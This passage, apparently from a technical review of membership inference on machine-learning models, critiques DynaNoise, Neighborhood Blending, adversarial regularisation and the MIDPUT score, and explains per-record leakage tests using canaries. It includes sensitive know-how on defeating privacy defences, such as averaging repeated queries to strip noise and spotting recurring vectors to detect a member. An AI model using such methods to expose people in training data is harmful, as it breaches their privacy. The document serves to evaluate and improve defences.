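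The provider chooses σ₀², λ and T. An online demonstration, *DynaNoise* (2026), sets them to 0.10, 3 and 4 as an example. The variance then runs from 0.10 to 0.40, so the standard deviation is only twice as large for the most confident answers as for the least confident.

The three-class vector from the MemGuard example, (0.90, 0.06, 0.04), has an entropy of 0.39, so R = 1 − 0.39/1.10 = 0.64. The noise variance is 0.10 × (1 + 3 × 0.64) = 0.29, a standard deviation of 0.54. The highest logit is 2.7 above the next one, so noise of this size will almost never change the label. Dividing the logits by 4, without adding noise, would turn the vector into (0.51, 0.26, 0.23).

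Most of the visible change therefore comes from the temperature, which is not random. An attacker who knows T can take the logarithms of the returned probabilities and multiply them by T. This recovers the noisy logits, apart from a constant that cancels out when comparing labels, so only the noise still hides the original logits. In Forough and Haddadi's tests, raising σ₀² or λ reduced attack success only a little, while raising the temperature had a clearer effect.

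Entropy is also a rough guide to risk, because a model can classify an easy non-member as confidently as a member. Forough and Haddadi justify using it by arguing that confident predictions are more sensitive to small changes in the input. In their image data, lower entropy was associated with greater sensitivity (correlations of −0.41 and −0.46), but in their text data the relationship was weak and in the opposite direction (+0.20).

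### Attack success with DynaNoise

Forough and Haddadi tested DynaNoise on CIFAR-10, on ten classes of ImageNet, and on SST-2, a set of sentences labelled positive or negative. They used AlexNet, an older image network, and DistilBERT, a small language model. Their six attacks were fixed thresholds on confidence and on loss, entropy, modified entropy, an attack classifier trained on a shadow model, and a version of LiRA.

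| Dataset | Test accuracy, before and after | Average attack accuracy, before and after | Best attack's accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 78.8%, 78.1% | 62.2%, 51.2% | 63.9%, 53.4% |
| ImageNet-10 | 79.6%, 79.6% | 57.6%, 55.1% | 60.0%, 59.4% |
| SST-2 | 86.4%, 86.1% | 54.4%, 50.1% | 56.7%, 50.2% |

The journal that published the paper lists the results as reproduced, so there is little reason to doubt the figures, but the attackers did not adapt to the defence. The confidence attack classified a record as a member if its highest probability was above 0.9. With ten classes and a temperature of 4, a record passes that threshold only if the model's original confidence was above roughly 0.9999998, assuming the other nine classes share the rest equally. The attack can fail just because the scale has changed, even if members still score higher than non-members. An attacker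 who knew about the temperature would lower the threshold.

The shadow models had the same problem, because Forough and Haddadi applied DynaNoise only to the target. On SST-2, four of the six attacks scored exactly 50.00%. An attack gets this score on a balanced test if it classifies every record the same way, which is probably what happened.

Their LiRA was also much weaker than the original. It used three shadow models instead of 256 and pooled their losses, which loses the record-by-record comparison that makes LiRA strong. Even on the undefended CIFAR-10 model, it scored 61.0%, slightly below the 61.8% of a fixed loss threshold.

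### MIDPUT, a single score for privacy and accuracy

To rank defences, Forough and Haddadi propose a score called MIDPUT, short for Membership Inference Defense Privacy-Utility Trade-off:

MIDPUT = average fall in attack accuracy − fall in test accuracy

On CIFAR-10, DynaNoise lowered attack accuracy by an average of 0.110 and test accuracy by 0.007, both relative to the undefended model. The difference gives a MIDPUT of about 0.103, the highest of the six defences compared. DynaNoise also had the highest MIDPUT on ImageNet-10, at 0.025, and the second highest on SST-2, at 0.041.

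An average over attacks is a poor guide to security, because a real attacker can choose the most effective one. On ImageNet-10, DynaNoise had the highest MIDPUT of the defences but only reduced the accuracy of the strongest attack, the loss threshold, from 60.0% to 59.4%. Forough and Haddadi warn against treating MIDPUT as a worst-case measure and advise readers to draw security conclusions from the individual attacks.

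MIDPUT also treats one percentage point of attack accuracy as worth one point of test accuracy. HAMP, which trains a model to be less confident and then randomises its scores, brought all six attacks down to 50% on CIFAR-10 but cost 4.5 points of test accuracy. A hospital might accept that price and an online shop might not, but MIDPUT ranks HAMP below DynaNoise for both. (The published score for HAMP is 0.067, although the accuracies in the same paper give 0.076. The ranking against DynaNoise is the same either way.)

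Results in the first version of the paper reveal another flaw in MIDPUT. Forough and Haddadi (2025) reported that DynaNoise cut the confidence attack's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 69.6% to 27.9%, and MIDPUT counted the whole fall as a gain in privacy. But an attacker who is right only 27.9% of the time can reverse every answer and be right 72.1% of the time, which is better than with no defence. If the test had more members than non-members, the low figure may only mean that the attack called nearly every record a non-member, which would not be a gain in privacy either.

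DynaNoise's MIDPUT on CIFAR-10 in that version was 0.331. It would have been 0.231 if attacks that did worse than guessing had been counted as equal to guessing. The final version used retrained models and more attacks, and none of its results for DynaNoise fall below 50%.

Because MIDPUT is built from attack accuracy, it can also miss a few people who are completely exposed.

### Averaging away the noise

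Suppose an attacker sends the same record n times and the defence draws independent noise with standard deviation σ each time. The average of the n noise values has standard deviation σ/√n, so 100 queries reduce it tenfold.

In the example above, the noise on each logit has a standard deviation of 0.54. Because both of the two highest logits are noisy, a single answer gives the gap of 2.71 between them with an error of about 0.77. If the attacker averages the log-probabilities over 100 answers, the error falls to about 0.08. After undoing the temperature, the attacker would usually recover the original confidence of 0.90 to within 0.01.

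DynaNoise is vulnerable to this in principle, because its algorithm draws new noise for every query. Forough and Haddadi acknowledge the problem but assume that repeated queries are rare or forbidden. They suggest storing each answer and returning it when the query is repeated, limiting the number of queries per record, or watching for suspicious patterns. Storing answers would stop exact repeats, but the provider would also have to recognise slightly altered copies. MemGuard handles both exact repeats and altered copies by rounding the record and using the rounded version to fix the random choice.

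Well before DynaNoise, Rahimian, Orekondy and Fritz warned in *Sampling Attacks* (2020) that an attacker could remove noise by querying repeatedly unless the noise grew with the number of queries. They proposed limiting the size of the logits and adding Gaussian noise to them, with differential privacy as the justification. In their formula, the standard deviation of the noise must be proportional to the number of queries, so 100 queries need 100 times as much noise as one.

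Newer defences still use the same basic idea. *Exposing and Defending Membership Leakage in Vulnerability Prediction Models* (2025) adds Gaussian noise to the logits and losses of models that detect software vulnerabilities. *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers* (2026) adds Laplace noise, which has heavier tails, to a classifier's logits. On one model this lowered an attack's AUC from 0.87 to 0.70, which leaves a good deal of leakage even if the attacker doesn't average repeated answers to reduce the noise.

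### How Neighborhood Blending works

Neighborhood Blending does not add noise to the model's answer. Zafar, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Neighborhood Blending*, return an average of the answers for a few training records instead, so that members and non-members both get answers typical of members:

1. Compute the model's predicted label for the query.
2. Take as candidates all the training records to which the model gives the same label.
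3. Give each candidate a score u, which is minus its distance from the query.
4. Multiply each score by ε/(2Δu), where ε is a privacy setting and Δu is the most that changing one record can alter a score. Add random noise from a Gumbel distribution and pick the m candidates with the highest totals.
5. Return the average of the model's confidence vectors for these m records.

Zafar and colleagues use m = 5 by default and recommend m = 3 for sparse data. The predicted label never changes, because every vector in the average has its largest entry in the same position.

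The choice of ε affects both how similar the selected records are to the query and how strong the privacy guarantee is. In their proofs, Zafar and colleagues assume that no two records are more than 2 apart, which makes Δu equal to 2. At ε = 1, a record identical to the query is then only e^0.5, or 1.65, times as likely to be picked first as one at the maximum distance. The selected neighbours would be close to a random sample of records with the same label, and the returned scores would carry little information beyond that label. At ε = 20 the ratio is about 22,000, so the selected records are similar to the query, but the privacy guarantee is very weak. The paper does not give the ε used in its experiments.

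Zafar and colleagues prove differential privacy only for the choice of neighbours. The defence then releases an average of those neighbours' confidence vectors, which come from a model trained on the same private data. The proof doesn't cover this release, so the evidence that the defence protects against membership inference is empirical.

### Attack success with Neighborhood Blending

Zafar and colleagues tested their defence on seven data sources, including the Purchase, Location and Texas data and CIFAR-10. Many of the target models were random forests or other classical models rather than neural networks. These are some of the results for an attack classifier trained on shadow models:

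| Target model | Attack accuracy, no defence | Attack accuracy, Neighborhood Blending |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest, Purchase100 | 97.9% | 51.3% |
| Random forest, Texas100 | 83.3% | 49.4% |
| Neural network, Location | 76.6% | 49.7% |
| Neural network, Purchase100 | 57.1% | 49.5% |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 70.7% | 61.8% |

The defence did much worse on the convolutional network, the only neural network for images in the tests. This may be because two pictures can have similar pixel values without showing similar things. Attacks that used thresholds on entropy and modified entropy mostly fell to between 50% and 55%, but some barely changed. For a logistic regression model on Iris, a dataset of only 150 flowers, the modified-entropy attack fell from 69% to 67%.

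Test accuracy does not fall, but the scores can change a lot. For the random forest on Purchase data with ten classes, the probability of the predicted label moved by 0.34 on average. The replacement scores come from training records, so they will tend to be too high for new records. A user could see a confidence of 90% when the model's original score was only 60%. The provider also has to keep the sensitive training data and search it for every query.

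Since the labels never change, the gap attack works as well as before. The neural network for the ten-class Purchase data had 100% training accuracy and 92.65% test accuracy, so the gap attack should be right 53.7% of the time. Zafar and colleagues report 50.4% for their attack on the defended network.

The same point undermines their comparison with MemGuard. They compare an attack accuracy of 49.4% against Neighborhood Blending on Texas100 with the 74.2% that Song and Mittal measured against MemGuard. But the 74.2% came from the gap attack, which would have been just as accurate on that model with Neighborhood Blending.

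### What the tests left out

| | DynaNoise | Neighborhood Blending |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow models trained with the defence on | No | Not reported |
| Label-only attacks | Not tested, declared out of scope | Not tested |
| TPR at low FPR | Not reported | Not reported |
| Repeated queries | Not tested, assumed to be rare | Not tested, although the attacker may send any number |
| Same random choice for the same record | No | No |

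No adaptive attack designed for either defence appears to have been published, so it is unknown how well either would withstand one. There is reason to expect such attacks to do better than the published ones, since *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* found that every defence it tried on full-size vocabularies still leaked once the attacker adapted.

An obvious test of DynaNoise is an attack that applies the same noise and temperature to the shadow models, resets the thresholds, and averages over repeated queries. Label-only attacks should work about as well as on the undefended model, because the noise rarely changes the label. When it does, an attacker can repeat the query and take the most common answer.

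Repeated queries would affect Neighborhood Blending differently, because each query draws a new set of neighbours. Averaging many answers therefore reveals the typical answer for the neighbourhood rather than the model's own answer for the query. But the algorithm doesn't exclude the query itself from the candidates. If the queried record is a member, its distance from itself is zero, so it is the most likely candidate to be picked, and when it is, it supplies a fifth of the average. An attacker could send the record many times and check whether one vector recurs in the averages. Whether this would work depends on ε and on how much the record's vector differs from those of its neighbours.

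## Adversarial regularisation: training a model against its own attacker

MemGuard, DynaNoise and Neighborhood Blending do not change the trained model, so they can do little about the gap between its training and test accuracy. A defence that changes the training could narrow this gap. In the best-known attempt, *Machine Learning with Membership Privacy using Adversarial Regularization*, Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018) train a classifier alongside a neural network that attacks it, and penalise the classifier when the attack succeeds. Regularisation refers to penalties that discourage a model from fitting its training data too closely.

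The idea comes from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fake images while another learns to tell them from real ones. Here the classifier takes the place of the first network, and learns to make its predictions for members look like its predictions for non-members.

### The objective and the two updates

The attack network h receives a record x, its true label y and the classifier's confidence vector f(x), and outputs the probability that the record is a member. It needs examples of non-members to learn from. These come from a reference set, a separate collection of records from the same population. The attacker's gain is

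G(f, h) = ½ · mean of log h(x, y, f(x)) over the training set + ½ · mean of log(1 − h(x, y, f(x))) over the reference set

The gain is 0 for an attack network that is always certain and always right, and log ½ = −0.69 for one that answers 0.5 every time. The full objective is

min over f of [ L(f) + λ · max over h of G(f, h) ]

where L(f) is the ordinary classification loss on the training set and λ sets the weight of privacy relative to accuracy. The inner maximisation looks for the strongest attack on the current classifier, and the outer minimisation looks for the classifier that does best against its strongest attack.

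In practice, training alternates between two updates:

1. Update the attack network. Draw equal numbers of training and reference records and change h to increase G. Do this k times.
2. Update the classifier. Draw new training records and change f to reduce the mean of loss(f(x), y) + λ · log h(x, y, f(x)).

Suppose an update would raise the classifier's confidence in a training record's true label from 0.55 to 0.99, and this would raise the attack network's estimate that the record is a member from 0.5 to 0.9. The classification loss would fall by log(0.99/0.55) = 0.59, but the penalty would rise by λ · log(0.9/0.5) = 0.59λ. At λ = 1, the two changes would cancel out. At λ = 3, which Nasr and colleagues used for Purchase100, the penalty would outweigh the reduction in classification loss, and the classifier would stay less confident.

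The classifier's update includes only half of the gain. As Kaplan, Xu and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Cautionary Tale*, the full objective also depends on the classifier's outputs for reference records, but Nasr and colleagues leave that term out. The reference records therefore influence the classifier only by training the attack network.

### The original results

Nasr and colleagues tested the method on Purchase100, Texas100 and CIFAR-100, using two image networks, AlexNet and DenseNet, for CIFAR-100. They assumed the attacker knew a quarter of the Purchase100 training set and half of each of the others. The attacker used these records to train an attack network. The last column of this table gives the accuracy of the gap attack, calculated from their training and test accuracies. Each cell shows the figure without the defence and then with it.

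| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Attack network's accuracy | Gap attack, from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase100 | 100%, 92.2% | 80.1%, 76.5% | 67.6%, 51.6% | 60.0%, 57.9% |
| Texas100 | 81.6%, 55.0% | 51.9%, 47.5% | 63.0%, 51.0% | 64.9%, 53.8% |
| CIFAR-100, AlexNet | 99.0%, 66.3% | 44.7%, 43.6% | 53.2%, 50.7% | 77.2%, 61.4% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 100%, 80.3% | 70.6%, 67.6% | 54.5%, 51.0% | 64.7%, 56.4% |

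Adversarial regularisation makes the gap attack less accurate on all four models, which MemGuard cannot do. But the gap attack is still more accurate than the attack network on every defended model. On the undefended AlexNet model, the gap attack would have been right 77.2% of the time, compared with 53.2% for the attack network, so the attack network was already weak without a defence.

This is surprising at first, because the attack network receives the true label and could work out whether the classifier's prediction was right. Part of the explanation is that Nasr and colleagues define attack accuracy as the average probability that the attack network gives to the correct answer, rather than how often its best guess is right. On the defended Purchase100 model, a careful attacker who knew only whether the prediction was right would put the probability of membership at only 0.55 after a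 correct prediction and 0.25 after a wrong one. These estimates average 52.3% on their measure, although an attacker who always chose the more likely answer would be right 57.9% of the time.

The results for different values of λ on Purchase100 show how misleading the attack network's accuracy can be:

| λ | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Attack network's accuracy | Gap attack, from the formula |
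|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no defence) | 100% | 80.1% | 67.6% | 60.0% |
| 1 | 98.7% | 78.3% | 57.0% | 60.2% |
| 2 | 96.7% | 77.4% | 55.0% | 59.7% |
| 3 | 92.2% | 76.5% | 51.8% | 57.9% |
| 10 | 76.3% | 70.1% | 50.6% | 53.1% |

Raising λ from 0 to 1 cut the attack network's accuracy by more than ten points but left the gap attack as accurate as before. At λ = 1, the defence was mostly confidence masking. The gap between training and test accuracy narrowed substantially only at λ = 10, and by then the model had lost ten points of test accuracy.

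The attack network's accuracy on Purchase100 also depended on the size of the reference set. It fell from 59.2% with 1,000 reference records to 52.8% with 5,000 and 50.6% with 30,000. Test accuracy fell from 80.0% to 76.4% over the same range.

Nasr and colleagues also compared their method with L2 regularisation, a standard technique that penalises large weights. An L2 penalty strong enough to cut their attack's accuracy to 50.6% reduced test accuracy to 32.1%, while adversarial regularisation reached the same attack accuracy with 70.1% test accuracy. But a much weaker L2 penalty cut the attack's accuracy from 67.6% to 60% and slightly raised test accuracy, from 80.1% to 81.3%. This protection looked poor compared with adversarial regularisation, which cut the attack's accuracy to 51.6%, but the two methods later turned out to give about the same protection against better attacks.

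### What the privacy proof covers

Nasr and colleagues write that their method "provably" achieves membership privacy, by which they mean that no attacker can tell the model's predictions on its training data from its predictions on other records from the same population. Their argument starts from a fixed classifier. Let p(v) be how often it returns the confidence vector v for members, and q(v) how often it returns v for non-members. The best attack network then answers

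p(v) / (p(v) + q(v))

If a vector is three times as common among members, for example, the answer is 0.75.

They then apply a theorem from the 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks. Among classifiers with the same classification loss, the best attacker gains least when p and q are identical, and its output is then always 0.5. They cite a second result from that paper to argue that the alternating updates eventually reach this point.

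Both results assume an idealised game in which the attack network can represent any function and finds its best response each time the classifier changes. The convergence result also assumes that training can adjust the distribution of outputs directly, whereas real training adjusts a network's weights and can get stuck. In the experiments, the attack network had only a handful of layers and received a limited number of updates. According to Kaplan and colleagues, the code that Nasr and colleagues released trains the attack network on 52 batches of records and then the classifier on two, which departs from the published algorithm and does not guarantee a best response either.

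Even a model that met the condition exactly could leak, because p and q do not include the true labels. For example, a model for a task with two equally common classes might always return either (0.9, 0.1) or (0.1, 0.9), and classify all members correctly but only 80% of non-members in each class. Each vector then makes up half of the outputs for members and half for non-members, so the two distributions are identical, but the gap attack is still right 60% of the time.

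The attack network used in training receives the true label, so the penalty discourages such a model even though the theorem allows it. But a condition that included the labels would require equal accuracy on members and non-members. The defended Purchase100 model fell well short of that, with accuracy 15.7 percentage points higher on members.

Another limitation is that the condition concerns the population as a whole. Suppose one patient has a very unusual record, and the model's confidence in the true label is 0.7 if the record was in the training data and 0.2 if it was not. Many other members and non-members also get scores of 0.7 or 0.2, so neither score looks suspicious. In a training set of 20,000, this record contributes only one part in 20,000 to the distribution p, so the penalty does little to reduce the gap between its two scores. But an attacker using LiRA, which sets a separate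 test for each record, would recognise 0.7 as a sign of membership.

The argument also assumes that the attacker sees only the model's output for the record itself. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) sets out the usual version of the guessing game, in which the attacker can query the model freely. The theorem does not rule out a model that treats members and non-members alike on the original records but differently on rotated or shifted copies.

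Experiments by Choquette-Choo and colleagues show that this can happen in practice, although they used a different kind of training. They trained CIFAR-10 models on shifted copies of each image as well as the originals, which raised test accuracy from 49.7% to 58.7% and made the attack on confidence vectors less accurate. But an attack that queried the model with shifted copies became more accurate, and did better than the confidence-vector attack did on models trained only on the originals.

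### Threshold attacks and early stopping

In 2020, Song and Mittal retrained the Purchase100 and Texas100 models with adversarial regularisation and attacked them by thresholding their confidence scores. They also compared them with a model whose training was stopped early, which Nasr and colleagues had not done.

A model usually learns the general patterns in its data early in training. Later passes over the same records improve test accuracy less and less, but the model keeps memorising individual records. Stopping early therefore reduces leakage but lowers accuracy slightly. For a fair comparison with the defended model, Song and Mittal saved an undefended model after each pass and chose the version whose test accuracy was closest to the defended model's.

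| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Attack network of Nasr and colleagues | Gap attack | Best threshold attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase100, no defence | 99.8% | 80.9% | 67.6% | 59.5% | 67.1% |
| Purchase100, adversarial regularisation | 92.7% | 76.6% | 51.6% | 58.1% | 59.5% |
| Purchase100, early stopping | 92.9% | 76.4% | not tested | 58.2% | 59.2% |
| Texas100, no defence | 81.0% | 52.3% | 63.0% | 64.4% | 67.8% |
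| Texas100, adversarial regularisation | 56.6% | 46.4% | 51.0% | 55.1% | 58.6% |
| Texas100, early stopping | 59.3% | 47.9% | not tested | 55.7% | 59.5% |

The threshold attacks were right 59.5% of the time on the defended Purchase100 model and 58.6% on the defended Texas100 model. The best attacks on the undefended models were right about 68% of the time, so the defence reduced leakage but left about half of the attacker's advantage over guessing.

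Much of the difference on Texas100 came from setting a separate threshold for each class. With a single threshold for all classes, the confidence attack on the defended model was right only 55.5% of the time. Song and Mittal suggest that neural-network attacks can also underestimate leakage because their designers choose unsuitable values for settings that a threshold attack doesn't have, such as the number of layers or the learning rate.

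Early stopping gave almost the same protection as adversarial regularisation. On Purchase100 the two methods differed by 0.3 points in attack accuracy and 0.2 points in test accuracy. On Texas100 the early-stopped model leaked slightly more but was also 1.5 points more accurate, so neither method was clearly better.

The two methods had similar training accuracies, which suggests that adversarial regularisation worked mainly by making the model fit its training data less closely. A developer could get this effect by training for less time, without using an attack network or setting aside a large reference set.

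Song and Mittal recommend early stopping as a baseline for any defence that lowers test accuracy. An undefended, fully trained model is too weak a baseline, because almost anything that makes a model fit its training data less closely will also make it leak less membership information. A model trained with a new defence should leak less than an early-stopped model with the same test accuracy.

Early stopping is a useful baseline but a modest defence, since attacks still reach about 59% accuracy against it. It is one of several ordinary measures that can reduce leakage. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* concludes that careful use of such measures can give strong practical protection without reducing accuracy, which further raises the standard for specialised defences.

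### Label-only attacks

Choquette-Choo and colleagues tested whether adversarial regularisation also protects against attackers who see only the predicted labels, not the confidence scores that the threshold attacks used. They trained models on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images and varied λ and k, the number of attack updates for each classifier update. With k = 1, some models kept the accuracy of the usual confidence-vector attack within three percentage points of random guessing.

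Label-only attacks on these models did much better, because the gap between training and test accuracy had hardly narrowed. Choquette-Choo and colleagues therefore classify adversarial regularisation as confidence masking, even though it is applied during training.

The defence had some effect on the labels. The best label-only attacks beat the gap attack by no more than three points, so an attacker gained little by sending altered copies of a record. But protecting against the gap attack itself required a large λ, which sharply reduced test accuracy. Accuracy ranged from 45% down to 20% across the settings tested, and was below 35% whenever λ was 3 or more. An undefended model trained on the same number of images reached 49.7%.

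These results are worse than those of Nasr and colleagues, whose defended models had clearly smaller gaps and lost one to four points of test accuracy. The size of the training sets may explain some of the difference. Nasr and colleagues used 10,000 to 50,000 records, while these results come from training on only 2,500 images, and memorising improves a model's fit much more when the training set is that small.

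The label-only tests, like Song and Mittal's, measured average accuracy. In a separate experiment on unusual records, Choquette-Choo and colleagues concluded that only strong L2 regularisation and differentially private training appeared to protect such records.

### The cost to the reference records

The reference set consists of real records, often about the same kind of people as the training set. A hospital that uses the records of 5,000 people to protect 10,000 other patients should also check how the defence affects the privacy of those 5,000, which Nasr and colleagues did not test.

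Kaplan and colleagues attacked both sets. In the standard version of adversarial regularisation, attacks on the reference records stayed at about 50%, the level of guessing. This makes sense because the classifier never trains on them directly.

Restoring the term that Nasr and colleagues had left out of the classifier's update changed the result. The classifier is then trained to make reference records look like members, and it can do this by becoming more confident about their true labels, much as if it were training on them. Attack accuracy on the reference records rose to 57.1% on Purchase100 and 53.4% on Texas100. This version follows the stated objective more closely, but it exposes people whom the original version barely exposed.

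Kaplan and colleagues also asked whether there was a better way to use the reference records. They proposed a simple alternative that trains on both sets but gives them different weights:

loss = (1 − w) · mean loss on the training set + w · mean loss on the reference set

With two sets of equal size, w = 0.5 is ordinary training on all the records. A smaller w protects the reference records more, and a larger w protects the training records more. On Purchase100, with 20,000 records in each set, the methods compared as follows:

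| Method | Test accuracy | Attack on training records | Attack on reference records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial regularisation, standard | 76.8% | 59.2% | 50.0% |
| Adversarial regularisation, with the missing term | 82.1% | 61.1% | 57.1% |
| Weighted training, reference records strongly protected, stopped early | 78.4% | 57.8% | 50.0% |
| Weighted training, both sets protected equally, stopped early | 83.6% | 54.7% | 54.9% |
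| Weighted training, almost all weight on the reference records | 83.8% | 51.0% | 66.7% |

If the reference records need strong protection, early-stopped weighted training is more accurate and harder to attack than standard adversarial regularisation. If the training and reference records matter equally, training on all 40,000 records and stopping early adds nearly seven points of test accuracy and lowers the attack on the training records to 54.7%, but the reference records become about as exposed as the training records.

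The last row applies when the reference records are public. The obvious approach is to train mostly on the public records and give the private ones very little weight. With this approach, attackers could identify the private records only 51.0% of the time, and test accuracy was higher than with either version of adversarial regularisation. Neither version could be tuned to give comparable protection, because changing λ did not let the classifier make fuller use of the reference records.

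The pattern was similar on the other datasets, though less uniform. On Texas100, standard adversarial regularisation reached 49.8% test accuracy, and the attack was 68.3% accurate on the training records. Weighted training without early stopping did slightly better on both measures, at 52.0% and 65.7%, and protected the reference records almost as well. These figures come from the most accurate model of each kind that met the limit on reference leakage, so a larger λ might have protected the training records better but reduced accuracy further.

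Adversarial regularisation was also much slower than weighted training. It took 95 seconds to train on Purchase100, compared with 10 seconds, and 33 minutes on CIFAR-100, compared with less than two.

### Later versions of the game

Despite these results, *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* still lists adversarial regularisation among the defences against membership inference, and other researchers have adapted it to image-generation models.

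*Privacy-Preserving Low-Rank Adaptation against Membership Inference Attacks for Latent Diffusion Models* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) applies adversarial regularisation to Stable Diffusion, which generates images by gradually removing noise. Users often adapt such a model to a small private collection of pictures with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The attack network takes the model's loss on a picture and its caption as input.

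Simply adding the attacker's gain to the training loss, as in 2018, protected the pictures but ruined the model. On a collection of Pokémon images, attack accuracy fell from 82.3% to 51.7%, but FID, an error measure for generated images, rose from 0.20 to 2.10. Luo and colleagues argue that the sum makes training unstable, because the slope of the loss can change abruptly even where the slope itself is small. In that case, convergence is not guaranteed. Their solution is to minimise a ratio instead:

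training loss / (1 − λG)

The gain G is negative when the attacker is guessing and approaches zero as the attack improves. With λ = 1, the denominator is 1.69 when the attacker is guessing and 1 when the attack is perfect, so a better attack makes the ratio larger. Luo and colleagues show that the size of the slope then limits how abruptly the slope can change. With the ratio, attack accuracy on the Pokémon images stayed at 52.0% and the FID fell to 0.32, close to that of the undefended model.

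They also measured TPR, this time at a false-positive rate of 5%, and the results were less consistent:

| Image collection | Attack accuracy, before and after | TPR at 5% FPR, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Pokémon | 82.3%, 52.0% | 4.4%, 4.5% |
| Celebrity photographs, small set | 91.5%, 56.0% | 81.3%, 17.3% |
| Celebrity photographs, larger set | 87.8%, 48.8% | 66.8%, 1.7% |

An attacker who guessed at random would have a TPR of 5%. On the Pokémon images, the attack could not identify members reliably even without the defence, so the large fall in accuracy is little evidence of how well the defence protects the most exposed pictures. On the small set of celebrity photographs, the defence prevented most identifications, but the attacker still found members at more than three times the rate of random guessing.

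The 1.7% on the larger set is worse than guessing, which may mean that the defence overcorrected and made members look less like members than non-members do. Luo and colleagues report only the AUC's distance from 0.5, but this implies that an attacker who read the scores in the right direction would reach about 0.6. They also tried an attack that uses the model's gradients and one that uses only its generated images, and the defence helped against both. Unlike LiRA, none of these attacks adjusts its test to the individual picture.

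*TIER*, from 2026, instead uses an internal attacker to check how well the defence is working. The developer trains this attacker, a classifier, on a shadow model. Separate penalties in the training loss provide the protection, so the target model doesn't learn to fool one particular attack network. But a developer who kept adjusting the penalties until the internal attack failed could still end up with a defence that works mainly against that attack.

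## How to measure leakage for the most exposed records

Nearly all the test results so far, including TPR at low FPR, are single figures for a whole dataset. In 2024, Aerni and colleagues argued that such a figure is of little use to any one person, because someone whose record leaks is no better off if other people's records are safe. They proposed evaluating defences by testing the attack on the most exposed records, adapting it to the defence, and comparing the defence with DP-SGD at similar accuracy.

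### A defence that exposes one person

To show what can go wrong, Aerni and colleagues invented a defence called "name and shame". It picks one record in advance and outputs 1 if that record is in the training set and 0 otherwise. This is useless as a model, but it perfectly protects every other record while always revealing whether the chosen one is a member.

Suppose an evaluator tests it on 50,000 records, a random half of which are members. The attacker may wrongly flag 0.1% of the non-members. For 49,999 of the records the attacker can only guess, and so catches about 0.1% of the members. If the named record is a member, the attacker catches that one too, which adds 1/25,000, or 0.004 percentage points, to the TPR. The named record is a member in only half of all random splits, so the average gain is 0.002 points, or 1/50,000. In general,

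TPR ≤ FPR + 1/|D|

where |D| is the number of records in the test. The attacker's TPR is therefore at most 0.102%, and no evaluator could tell that from guessing. With 500,000 records the limit would be 0.1002%, so a developer could make this defence look even better just by testing it on more people.

### An early risk score for individual records

Real models don't single out one record on purpose, but there was already evidence in 2020 that their risks are uneven. Song and Mittal defined a privacy risk score, the probability that a record is a member given the model's output for it. If members and non-members are equally likely beforehand, the score is

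r = P(output | member) / (P(output | member) + P(output | non-member))

They estimated both probabilities from a shadow model, separately for each class, and used the modified entropy in place of the full confidence vector. To check the score, they grouped records with similar scores and counted the members in each group. On three Purchase100 models, the typical error was between 0.05 and 0.09. When they treated the output of a neural-network attack as a probability instead, the error was about 0.25.

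Adversarial regularisation lowered the average score on Purchase100, but several training records scored above 0.8 on the defended model and none did on the undefended one. The defence may have made a few people easier to identify while helping most of the others. However, the differences are small, and errors in the scores could explain some of them.

The score compares a record with others in its class, so it can miss an unusual record if the model's confidence on it looks ordinary. The penalty in adversarial regularisation has the same weakness. To find out how exposed such a record is, an evaluator has to compare models trained with and without it.

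### Twenty thousand models

Aerni and colleagues made this comparison for every training image in CIFAR-10, using 20,000 undefended models. Each model was trained on a random half of the 50,000 images, so each image was in the training data of 10,000 models. They used 64 of the models as shadow models for LiRA and attacked the other 19,936. They summarised the same attack scores in two ways.

The usual method is to set a separate threshold for each model, at which the attacker wrongly flags 0.1% of that model's non-members. At these thresholds, the attacker identified about 4% of the members on average.

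The alternative is to test one image at a time across all the models. The threshold is set separately for each image, and the attacker may wrongly call the image a member for 0.1% of the models trained without it. For the most exposed image, the attacker recognised 99.9% of the models trained with it. The attack was wrong about 10 times among the roughly 10,000 models trained with that image, and about 10 times among the roughly 10,000 trained without it.

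The most exposed images were mislabelled, such as people labelled "truck"; ambiguous, such as a bird on a car; or untypical, such as a boat on land or an aeroplane without wings. A model that was not trained on the picture of the people will give "truck" a low probability, and a model can only learn that label by memorising the picture. *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* similarly found in 2025 that records far from the centre of their class are particularly vulnerable.

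### Canaries instead of thousands of models

Measuring a false-positive rate of 0.1% on a single record takes thousands of models, because at that rate an attacker wrongly identifies the record as training data in only one of every 1,000 models trained without it. Few researchers could train 20,000 models for every defence they want to test.

Aerni and colleagues pool the results for 500 canaries across 64 models, and put each canary in the training data of a randomly chosen half of the models. Each model takes a turn as the target while the other 63 serve as shadow models. This gives 64 × 500 = 32,000 guesses, half of them about non-members, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% corresponds to 16 false positives.

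The measured leakage depends heavily on the choice of canaries. With 500 random images, the result would be close to the 4% for the whole dataset. Even the 500 most exposed images give only 63%, because exposure falls quickly after the first few, and an evaluator would need the 20,000 models to find them. Aerni and colleagues instead gave random wrong labels to random images. The attack was about as successful on these canaries as on the single most exposed real image.

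Training on one canary must also not help the model learn the others. A single picture of a boat on land is untypical, but a model trained on hundreds of them would learn that boats can be on land. It would then recognise such a picture even without having trained on it, and the difference that LiRA measures would shrink. Random wrong labels avoid this problem because they have no pattern to learn.

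For their tests of defences, Aerni and colleagues replaced 500 ordinary images with canaries and kept the other 49,500 images in every model's training data. The replacement lowered test accuracy by about half a percentage point at most. On an undefended model, the attack identified 13.4% of ordinary images and 100% of canaries at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Across the five defences, the share of images identified was between 2 and more than 50 times higher for canaries than for ordinary images. Using canaries also changed the ranking of the defences.

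### Fitting the test to the defence: self-supervised learning

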